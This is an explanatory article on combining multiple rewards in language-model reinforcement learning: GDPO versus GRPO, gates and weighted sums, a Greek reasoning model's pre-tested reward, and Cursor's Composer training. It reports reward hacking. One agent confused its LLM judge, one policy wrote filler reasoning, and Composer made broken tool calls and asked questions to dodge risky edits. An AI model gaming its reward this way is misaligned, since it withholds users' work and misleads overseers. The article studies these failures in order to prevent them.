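*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), developed at NVIDIA, also normalizes each reward within the group, but it multiplies each result by a weight before adding them. It then normalizes these sums across the batch so that advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. In a few runs without this last step, training failed to converge.

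The weakness of equal-weight sums, described earlier, is that they give a correct but badly formatted answer the same total as a wrong but well-formatted one. If two of eight rollouts are correct but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and two are wrong and badly formatted, the first six all get the same total.

| Rollout | Total reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before batch normalization |
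|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bad format (2) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong, good format (4) | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, bad format (2) | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GDPO ranks the correct rollouts higher because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group. Two correct rollouts out of eight give a normalized accuracy reward of +1.73, while four well-formatted ones give a normalized format reward of +1. If four rollouts were correct and only two well formatted, GDPO would favor well-formatted wrong answers over badly formatted correct ones. Without weights, it favors the goal that fewer rollouts meet, which matches the developer's priorities only when the more important goal is also the harder one.

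Separate normalization also fails to distinguish rollouts when two equally weighted rewards are exact opposites. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of three rollouts that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They say that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages, but with equal weights the normalized values cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO.

With weights, GDPO largely solves the problem with the 0.1 bonus. If half the rollouts earn the bonus, its normalized values are +1 and −1. A weight of 0.1 turns them into +0.1 and −0.1, whether all the rollouts are correct or only half are. The developer must apply the weight after normalization, because a smaller raw bonus would normalize to the same +1 and −1.

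The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call outside tools, such as a weather service. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B correct format | 3B accuracy | 3B correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
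| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The researchers also trained the 1.5B model with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy reached 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but no output had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training, but the difference in reward ranges is another possible explanation. Correctness spans six points and format only one, so format has little influence unless the rollouts tie on correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the format reward in those tied groups. This distorts the effect of a small weight, but it may also be what allows the model to learn a small reward.

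In the second experiment, three models trained on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME 2024, where the limit was hardest to meet.

| Model | Accuracy before, with GRPO, with GDPO | Responses over the limit before, with GRPO, with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
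| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO had fewer length violations than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, by less than a point. The claim by Liu, Dong and colleagues that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" therefore holds for length but not for accuracy. The length reward still reduced accuracy on AIME under GDPO, where all three models scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower than before training.

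Other researchers have since adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists it as a method for training on several rewards.

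### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Writing less is easier than solving competition problems, and in the mathematics experiment, models trained with either algorithm earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps while their accuracy fell. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to protect accuracy by lowering the weight of the length reward on the 7B model. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit. The model clearly wrote more on AIME only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

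The break-even rule for language bonuses helps explain this. With a weight of 0.5, the policy earns more reward by shortening its response unless doing so lowers accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are that sensitive to length, so a weight of 0.5 has much the same effect as a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 25 points, and shortening probably lowers accuracy by more than that on some AIME problems. The calculation applies directly to summed rewards and only roughly to GDPO, which rescales the rewards.

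The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. Alibaba's gated penalty for shopping queries works similarly. Suppose that a policy solves a problem 60% of the time with a long response and 40% with a short one, and that the length reward has a weight of 0.25. If any short response earns the length reward, short responses average 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 and long ones 0.60, so the policy shortens its reasoning. If only correct short responses earn it, they average 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50, so the policy favors the longer reasoning. The reported results are for the 7B model on AIME.

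| Length reward goes to | Algorithm | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Correct short responses only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Correct short responses only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the condition and GDPO, accuracy rose above its starting point while most responses still met the limit. GRPO benefited less, gaining 3.1 points on AIME but losing about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. The condition also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable. As the researchers lowered the weight of the conditional reward from 1.0 to 0.25, the share of long responses rose steadily.

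A third experiment tested the effect of adding another reward. The 7B model wrote programs and was rewarded based on the share of tests passed and the length of correct solutions. A second version added a reward for code that runs without errors. The figures below are averages over four sets of programming problems.

| Rewards | Algorithm | Tests passed | Responses over the limit | Programs with errors |
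|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length | GRPO | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Tests, length and errors | GRPO | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Tests, length and errors | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

The extra reward, for error-free code, cut errors by about a third under both algorithms. Under GDPO, it also lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points, which erased GDPO's lead on that measure. *MO-GRPO* predicts some loss. If K uncorrelated rewards have equal weight after normalization, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the combined advantage. That is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three, so each new reward weakens the influence of the others. This reward is also easy to earn without solving the problem, since a program that does nothing runs without errors. The researchers don't report that the model exploited this.

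A bachelor's thesis from the University of Groningen reports a far larger difference, 48.4% with two reward terms compared with 22.8% and 29.9% with more. This is weak evidence that the number of terms caused the difference, because it comes from a single student project and adding a term also changes the balance among the existing ones.

### Gates, products and weighted sums

For its own method, *R3S* uses a much stricter rule than Magistral. An output earns 0 unless it has a valid format, stays in the user's language and contains no repetition. If it meets all three conditions, it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one.

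This removes the need to choose a weight for each term, but it makes every condition as important as correctness. The repetition rule, for instance, rejects any output that repeats a run of 20 tokens. A correct solution that restates a long equation could break that rule and score lower than a wrong answer that follows it.

A gate with several conditions also gives the policy fewer fully rewarded outputs to learn from. If the policy solves 30% of problems and meets each of three conditions 80% of the time, independently, only 0.3 × 0.8³, or 15%, of its rollouts earn the full reward. In a group of six rollouts, the size used in *R3S*, the chance that at least one earns it is 63%, compared with 88% if only correctness mattered. If the policy meets each condition only 30% of the time, the chance falls to 5%. Groups without such a rollout can still teach the policy to meet the conditions, but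 they contain no correct answer that earns the full reward. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B under a strict format penalty, described earlier, shows that training can fail when a model starts far from the required format.

Liu, Wang and colleagues recover some of the lost groups with hints. When all six responses to a question are wrong, they sample six more with the first 200 or so tokens of a correct English solution in the prompt. This produced at least one correct response 70% to 80% of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the share of responses that were both correct and in the user's language from 44.1% to 46.5%. But if one of the original six is correct and breaks the language rule, the policy gets no hint, and that response still gets a reward of 0.

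Their complete method, which also trains the model to translate questions, reached at least 99.9% language consistency on all three models. Compared with accuracy-only training, accuracy in the five languages was 5.7 points lower on the weakest model, 0.7 points lower on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.7 points higher on Qwen3-4B. Because the method changes the training data as well as the reward, these results can't show whether the gate is better than a bonus.

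*SAIL-RL* (2025), a method for models that reason about images and text, multiplies rewards together. The product is zero when any factor is zero, as with a gate, but it also responds to partial scores. Three scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, and three scores of 0.5 to 0.13. A policy that is mediocre at everything therefore receives very little reward, which makes early progress hard to detect.

*ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) combines its rewards in a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for language, 0.1 for format and 0.3 for a repetition penalty. Before weighting, the first three terms range from 0 to 1 and the penalty from −1 to 0. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, while a correct answer with the worst scores on the other terms still earns about 0.7. These weights rank every correct answer above every wrong one without a gate, so a correct answer in the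 wrong format still earns its accuracy reward.

They first fine-tuned two models on translated reasoning examples, separately for each language, and then trained them with this reward. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

| Language | SmolLM3-3B | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5, 55.8, 63.7 | 59.9, 42.6, 60.7 |
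| Italian | 64.9, 64.6, 70.2 | 63.3, 44.2, 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0, 62.5, 63.0 | 69.9, 51.7, 57.6 |
| French | 64.5, 60.9, 61.8 | 67.9, 45.4, 58.7 |

All eight final models always reasoned in the target language, whereas the original models always reasoned in English. Average scores in German and Italian at least matched the originals', but those in Spanish and French fell by 2.7 to 12.3 points. The averages also don't reveal some larger losses on hard questions. OpenThinker's score on German GPQA fell from 44.3% to 28.6%, while its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 70.0% to 81.4%.

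The weights probably don't explain much of this pattern, because they were the same in every run. Most of the damage came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning repaired some or all of it in every case. Fine-tuning had also moved between 72.5% and 96.5% of the reasoning into the target language before the language reward took effect. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test other weights, so their results show that this mixture can work but not that any of the four weights is well chosen.

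### Why these rewards change the best policy

Researchers often call all of these additions reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add a reward for moving from state s to state s′ of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

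where γ is the discount factor. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. With γ at 1, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel when the rewards are added up. If every finished output has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. The additions can guide the policy along the way, but they can't make one complete response better than another.

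Suppose a partial response has a potential of 0.1 while its reasoning is in French, and 0 otherwise. The model would gain 0.1 when it began reasoning in French and lose it at the end of the response. GRPO compares only total scores, so this temporary gain would have no effect.

Magistral's bonus is different because the model keeps it. By the break-even rule, a bonus of 0.1 beside 0.9 for correctness makes the user's language the better choice whenever using it lowers accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points. The best policy can therefore be one that solves fewer problems. Mistral wants the model to use the user's language, and a term that left the best policy unchanged would not achieve this. The weight sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for it.

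### What other open-model developers disclose

Liu, Dong and colleagues report that a later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also combines rule-based outcome rewards with length penalties and language consistency rewards. DeepSeek stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, which prevents a small bonus from being scaled up to full strength when every answer is correct.

Their account doesn't include the weights, and the reports on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi k1.5 also omit the weight given to length. Outsiders can therefore learn which behaviors these developers rewarded, but not how much accuracy the developers were willing to give up for each one.

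## A Greek reasoning model whose reward was attacked before training

Developers often discover a loophole in a reward only after a policy has learned to use it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) wrote 28 attacks on their reward and fixed the loopholes they found before training a model to reason in Greek. They also set their standards for success in advance and trained one model on random rewards for comparison.

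### What fine-tuning left unfixed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, of Sophea AI in Athens, started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active per token. They tested it on 5,156 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. They counted a chain of thought as Greek if at least 90% of its letters were Greek, and by that standard the model never reasoned in Greek. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples in Greek and English, it did so on 98.0% of the questions.

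Three defects remained. On 24.1% of the questions, the model left out the answer line that the prompt asked for, and on 3.5% its answer leaked into the reasoning section. It followed instructions to reason in English about a Greek question only 44.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for instructions to reason in Greek about an English question.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos argue that imitation probably can't eliminate leaks, because the model is trained only on good examples and never learns that a leak is worse. Reinforcement learning compares outputs with and without the defect. The argument is weaker for missing answer lines, because when they fine-tuned OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, adding a small number of examples that ended correctly cut missing lines from 70% to 26%.

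### Five terms and two gates

A program computes the whole reward, with no language model as judge.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Correctness | A final answer equal to the known number |
| Format | The requested answer line |
| Termination | Finishing within 1,536 tokens |
| Language consistency | Reasoning in the language of the question, or in another language if the prompt asks for it |
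| Override obedience | Following an explicit instruction about the language of reasoning |

An output that hits the token limit earns nothing for correctness, even if it contains the right number.

The other terms are subject to two gates. The first lets the language terms count toward the reward only if the reasoning still has a minimum number of letters after the program removes code and formulas. Otherwise, two Greek words beside a page of algebra could count as reasoning in Greek. The second withholds every behavioral term unless the reasoning contains an intermediate value that isn't just the answer restated. For the sum of the primes below 20, a partial sum such as 17 would pass, but repeating 77 would not.

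The second gate deliberately doesn't depend on length, so padding alone can't satisfy it. It is still a proxy, because a program can easily check that 17 differs from 77, but checking that 17 is a step towards 77 is much harder. The paper describes no test of whether the intermediate value is relevant.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos don't give the weights of the five terms, so readers can't tell whether a wrong answer that earns every auxiliary term could outscore a correct one that earns none.

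### Twenty-eight attacks on the reward

Each attack is an output designed to earn reward it doesn't deserve or to make the program fail. The paper describes them by type.

| Attack | Weakness it tests |
|---|---|
| An answer line with no reasoning | Paying for an answer without any work |
| Fluent Greek that calculates nothing, including a version ten times as long | Paying for language or length alone |
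| A list of possible answers, or a spray of numbers | Accepting any number that matches |
| English text inside a code block | Ignoring English because the language check removes code |
| Numbers written in another country's format | Misreading decimal points and commas |
| An output that stops in the middle of a number | Accepting an unfinished answer |
| Pairs that obey and disobey a language instruction | Failing to score the disobedient output lower |
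| Outputs meant to crash the program | Stopping or corrupting the training run |

The suite caught three exploits in the draft reward. The paper describes one of them, fluent Greek with no calculation, which earned full marks and led to the gate on intermediate values. The policy in Logic-RL wrote similar filler in its reasoning section, but Xie and colleagues discovered it during training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found their exploit before any policy could learn it, which matters because correcting a reward does not remove a habit that training has already reinforced.

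### The checker that misread Greek numbers

They found another error by rereading the code that had scored their earlier benchmarks. Greek uses a point to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred and 3,5 means three and a half. The code deleted commas and read the rest as an English number. It read 17.500 as 17.5 and marked a correct answer wrong. It also read 3,5 as 35, which could cause it to mark a wrong answer correct.

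The fine-tuned model wrote six of its mathematics answers with a Greek thousands separator, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were correct. That lowered the mathematics score by only 0.45 points, but the same error could do more harm if the program supplied the reward in training. If all eight rollouts for a problem are correct and one writes the answer as 17.500, GRPO would discourage that rollout as the only wrong one in the group. Across many problems, the policy would learn to avoid the Greek format.

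Policies do learn to work around such errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a policy that began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected English. It also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation.

Errors in the policy's favor can be much worse if the policy can trigger them at will. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker wrongly rewarded any output containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The Greek decimal error would be harder to exploit, because a policy would have to know the right digits to benefit from writing 3,5 when the answer is 35, and it could then write 35 instead.

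Kirouane and Petrocheilos replaced the faulty code with a parser that reads numbers by each language's conventions, and added this error to the attack suite.

### A reward term that received no input

The attack suite missed one failure. In a pilot run, the program that computed the reward didn't receive the instruction about which language to use, so the override term gave every output zero. The run continued without an error message.

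The run trained on the other reward terms, although it appeared to test the override reward. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos hadn't noticed, they could have concluded that rewarding obedience doesn't work. The attack suite couldn't detect the problem because it tests how the reward scores its inputs, and one input was missing. The training program now won't start an override run if the data contain no instructed prompts, and it checks afterwards that those prompts reached the reward.

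### How much testing in advance can catch

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends testing every verifier before training. In its experiments on mathematics, code and calls to outside tools, even a simple search could exploit realistic verifier bugs to get high rewards for wrong answers. The paper advises developers to compare a permissive version of the verifier with a stricter one and inspect the cases where their results differ.

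The training data need checking too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solutions from the data used to fine-tune a coding model. Of these, 19.4% passed their tests even though they behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task. When a language model was asked to write better tests, 61.9% of the new tests made the opposite error and rejected the correct solution.

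*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a loophole found during training. An agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which caused the language model judging them to make mistakes. Adding a style check stopped the exploit. The paper also tests its checker by altering correct solutions in ways known either to make them wrong or to leave them correct. This catches wrongly rejected answers as well as wrongly accepted ones, whereas most of the attacks on the Greek model's reward test for undeserved rewards.

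An attack suite covers only the tricks its designers think of. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to resist known tricks, but a new search still found phrases that fooled such judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore saved every rollout with its score on each term, so they could trace a suspicious result to the text behind it. They report no loopholes that the policy found during training, but they don't describe a systematic search of the saved rollouts.

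### Four runs that differed only in their reward

The training set had 2,000 prompts: 800 problems in Greek, the same 800 in English, and 400 prompts with an explicit instruction about which language to reason in. Some of those instructions matched the language of the question, so the policy couldn't succeed by always switching languages. Each run used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and took about 39 hours on two processors.

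The token limit was originally 1,024, and about 90% of outputs hit it. If each rollout has a 90% chance of being cut off, 43% of groups of eight contain no finished output, so correctness can't distinguish between the rollouts in those groups. Kirouane and Petrocheilos raised the limit to 1,536.

They trained four versions, or arms, from the same fine-tuned model, with the same data, random seed and hardware. One arm rewarded correctness, format and termination. A second added language consistency to those rewards, and a third added both language consistency and override obedience. The fourth received random rewards.

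They set these rules before training:

- A result doesn't count as a success if Greek reasoning falls below 97.0%.
- Missing answer lines must fall below 10%, and leaks to 1.5% or less.
- Obedience to the instruction to reason in English must rise by at least 15 points and reach 60% before they call it trainable. A rise of less than 5 points counts as no effect.
- They withdraw any improvement that the random-reward arm matches.
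- They don't claim a change in accuracy smaller than 7.7 points, the spread they had measured between random seeds.

### Why one arm received random rewards

A model's accuracy sometimes rises even when the reward ignores its output. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

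A format reward raised the same Qwen model's score by 13.8 points, less than the random reward did. This makes it harder to credit the format reward for Xin and colleagues' gains on that model, but not for their gains on Llama.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the gains. Shao and colleagues found that training strengthened a habit the model already had, reasoning in Python code without running it. Before training, answers that used code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. They suggest that GRPO's clipping favors outputs that are already likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test problems in the model's original training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to explain the gains, and report similar gains on models outside the Qwen-Math family.

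Whatever the cause, a developer who compares a trained model only with its starting point can mistake this effect for the effect of the reward. A random-reward arm gets the same training, but its rewards carry no information about which outputs are good, so gains that appear only in the other arms more likely come from their rewards.

A single random-reward run is a weak control, however, because results can vary enormously between runs. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one OLMo checkpoint 16 times on the same stored responses with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, a jump that a single run could easily miss.

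The starting model also matters. Shao and colleagues saw minimal gains from nearly all rewards in models that had already undergone reinforcement learning. The Greek model started from a released reasoning model that had probably had such training, so random rewards were likely to produce a flat result.

### What changed and what didn't

The results come from the 5,156 Greek questions, except for the two instruction columns, which use separate tests of about 1,000 questions each.

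| Arm | Greek reasoning | Accuracy | Missing answer line | Leaks | Obeys "reason in English" | Obeys "reason in Greek" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% | 73.7% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 44.8% | 83.7% |
| Random rewards | 98.06% | 74.0% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 44.1% | 83.8% |
| Correctness, format and termination | 98.22% | 77.2% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 48.8% | 84.7% |
| The same, plus language | 98.02% | 77.2% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 45.9% | 84.5% |
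| The same, plus language and override | 98.27% | 77.0% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 53.9% | 85.7% |

All three informative rewards nearly eliminated missing answer lines and leaks, easily meeting the targets. Random rewards reduced missing lines by only 2 points and left leaks almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the informative rewards caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which term was responsible. The correctness term checks for the answer on the requested line, so it may have taught the format by itself, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero. None of the five terms specifically targets leaks, which probably mostly disappeared as the model learned to put its answer in the right place.

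The override result was less clear. Obedience rose by 9.1 points to 53.9%, but the rule required a 15-point rise and a level of 60%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore say that obedience responds to the reward but don't call it trainable.

The override term also accounts for only part of the rise. The arm with neither language term gained 4.0 points, and the full reward gained 5.1 points more than that. The language term alone did not help, even though it rewarded the instructed language when a prompt specified one. One possible reason is that 1,600 of the 2,000 prompts had no such instruction, and on those the term rewarded reasoning in the language of the question. The differences between these arms are small enough that some could be due to chance.

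Kirouane and Petrocheilos nearly used the wrong baseline in this evaluation. When they reran the starting model, it left out the answer line on 1.1% of questions instead of 24.1%, because a default setting had switched off its reasoning. If they had tested the trained models in the same way and compared them with the old figure, even training on random rewards would probably have appeared to fix the format.

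### Why the model kept reasoning in Greek

The model trained without a language reward still reasoned in Greek on 98.22% of the questions. The paper's abstract says that Greek reasoning survived an "accuracy-only gradient", but this model was also rewarded for format and termination. Even so, no part of its reward favored Greek, and small models in other experiments stopped using the user's language under similar conditions.

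One likely reason is that English offered this model little advantage. In an earlier test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave a fine-tuned model the same questions and varied only the language of its reasoning. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points, well within the noise, so an accuracy reward did little to favor switching to English.

The policy also rarely responded to Greek questions in another language. If 2% of rollouts for these questions aren't in Greek, only about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one such rollout. The training was short, with 16,000 rollouts per arm. A longer run, or a language in which the model reasons less well, could still produce a drift to English.

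The model already kept to Greek, so the language reward had almost nothing to improve. Accuracy stayed at 77.2% when the reward was added, but this is weak evidence of how the reward would affect accuracy in a model that had to change languages.

### How many training runs a small cost requires

The 7.7-point threshold came from an experiment with supervised fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same Qwen model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters. They tested each model on 1,000 questions.

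| Seed | Average score | Missing answer line |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% |

The scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst of these runs was larger than any accuracy difference the researchers had previously attributed to better data or a better recipe. But all three models almost always reasoned in Greek, so a single run is much better evidence about language than about accuracy.

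To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

training runs per reward, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 4.4, this gives the following numbers.

| True difference in accuracy | Runs needed per reward |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 |
| 5 points | 17 |
| 2 points | 102 |
| 1 point | 407 |

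Each run takes 78 processor-hours, so detecting a 2-point drop would take about 16,000 processor-hours for the two rewards being compared. Most auxiliary terms could plausibly lower scores by a point or two, and almost no developer trains enough models to find out. DeepSeek's ablation of its language reward, for example, compared one run with the reward to one without it.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. If σ is 2.3, detecting a 2-point difference would take 28 runs per reward. Reinforcement learning may also vary less than fine-tuning, since all four arms started from the same model and training changed it relatively little. Much of the spread came from one run that left out 41% of its answer lines, a problem that the informative rewards largely removed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran each reinforcement-learning arm only once, so they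 couldn't measure how much those results vary.

The noise also affects claims about format. One of the three fine-tuned models left out only 3% of its answer lines without any reinforcement learning, so a different seed might have avoided much of the defect. The drop from 24.1% to 2.5% is still convincing because all four arms started from the same model and only those with informative rewards improved that much.

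The accuracy results support much weaker conclusions. Adding the language and override terms changed the score by 0.2 points or less, so there is no sign of a large loss of accuracy. But if reinforcement-learning runs vary as much as the fine-tuning runs did, the uncertainty in such a comparison is about 12 points in either direction. The effect of the format and termination terms on accuracy is unknown because no arm rewarded correctness alone. The study also does not establish that reinforcement learning raised accuracy, since the gain of 3.5 points is within the seed noise. The final score remains below the original Qwen model's 80.6%.

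Noise between training runs is less of a problem when developers can test a change on a model they have already trained. Without any retraining, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that applying a repetition penalty during text generation lowered their fine-tuned model's score by 9.7 points. A reward affects a model only through training, so any drop in score it causes is much harder to measure.

All the reinforcement-learning results come from one Qwen model. The researchers released the version trained with the override reward, so they had an interest in its success. Their measure of Greek reasoning also counts letters. In a separate check, a single annotator without guidelines labelled the language of each sentence in only about 150 chains of thought per condition. Neither check measures whether a Greek reader would find the reasoning clear.

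## Loopholes found by Cursor's Composer and other deployed models

Kirouane and Petrocheilos could attack their reward before training because a program computed all of it from the model's output. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, can't test its whole reward this way because part of it depends on how users react. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on those reactions, and two loopholes that appeared during that training.

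### From a user's reaction to a reward

Composer calls tools that read files, edit code and run commands. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments, but also on real use, because users are much harder to simulate than computers. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the model, tests it and releases the new checkpoint if the tests show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

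Jackson and colleagues don't publish Composer's reward formula. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified one for an earlier model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

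0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to suggest something only when p is above 25%. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the model mainly stopped making ones they would have rejected.

Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing was deliberate. Composer's loopholes came from similar zeros that Cursor hadn't planned.

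### Broken tool calls on hard tasks

Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so an invalid call could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Under the update rule that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give for Tab, neither an output with a reward of 0 nor a discarded output changes the model. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so the updates make them less likely. The probability they lose goes to other outputs, including broken calls, which can therefore become more common without any update directly reinforcing them.

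The table shows the incentive with illustrative values of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

| Chance of success | Valid attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

When Cursor discarded broken calls, a broken call had a higher expected reward than an attempt whose chance of success was below one half, just as a refusal can score higher on average than a likely wrong answer. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples. With the values in the last column, even an attempt with a 10% chance of success has a higher expected reward than a broken call.

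Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor monitors tool errors in its product, with alerts that fire when errors rise well above the usual rate for a particular tool and model. Such an alert could show a sudden increase in broken calls, but not whether the reward had caused it.

Counting a broken call as negative may also do little in a long task. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one failed call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole rollout. For that later model, Cursor added a training signal that applies only to the turn with the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities, then trains the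 model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

### Questions in place of risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues report that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and that editing rates would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not changed the reward.

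Cursor doesn't describe the quirk. One simple reward that would have this effect subtracts 1 point for a bad edit and gives nothing for a good one. The table compares it with a reward that also gives 1 point for an edit the user keeps. Both rewards are illustrations, and the numbers aren't Cursor's.

| Chance that the user keeps the edit | Edit, only bad edits scored | Edit, good edits scored too | Clarifying question |
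|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.1 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |

If the reward only penalizes bad edits, asking a question always earns a higher reward than editing, even when the user would almost certainly keep the edit. If it also rewards good edits, the policy should edit whenever the chance of success is above one half. Tab's simplified reward has the same kind of threshold, at 25%.

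Cursor caught the decline by monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise editing, but it doesn't say what the new rule is. This loophole is harder to close than the first because questions are sometimes useful, while broken tool calls never are. A large enough penalty for every question would teach the model to guess what an ambiguous request meant.

Testing each checkpoint before release might not have caught the decline either. If each checkpoint edited 0.5% less often than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming. But with a release every five hours, or about 33 a week, the editing rate would fall by 15% in a week. A chart of the rate over time would show this drift.

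### The gains Cursor reports

Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. It reported that the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, or say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

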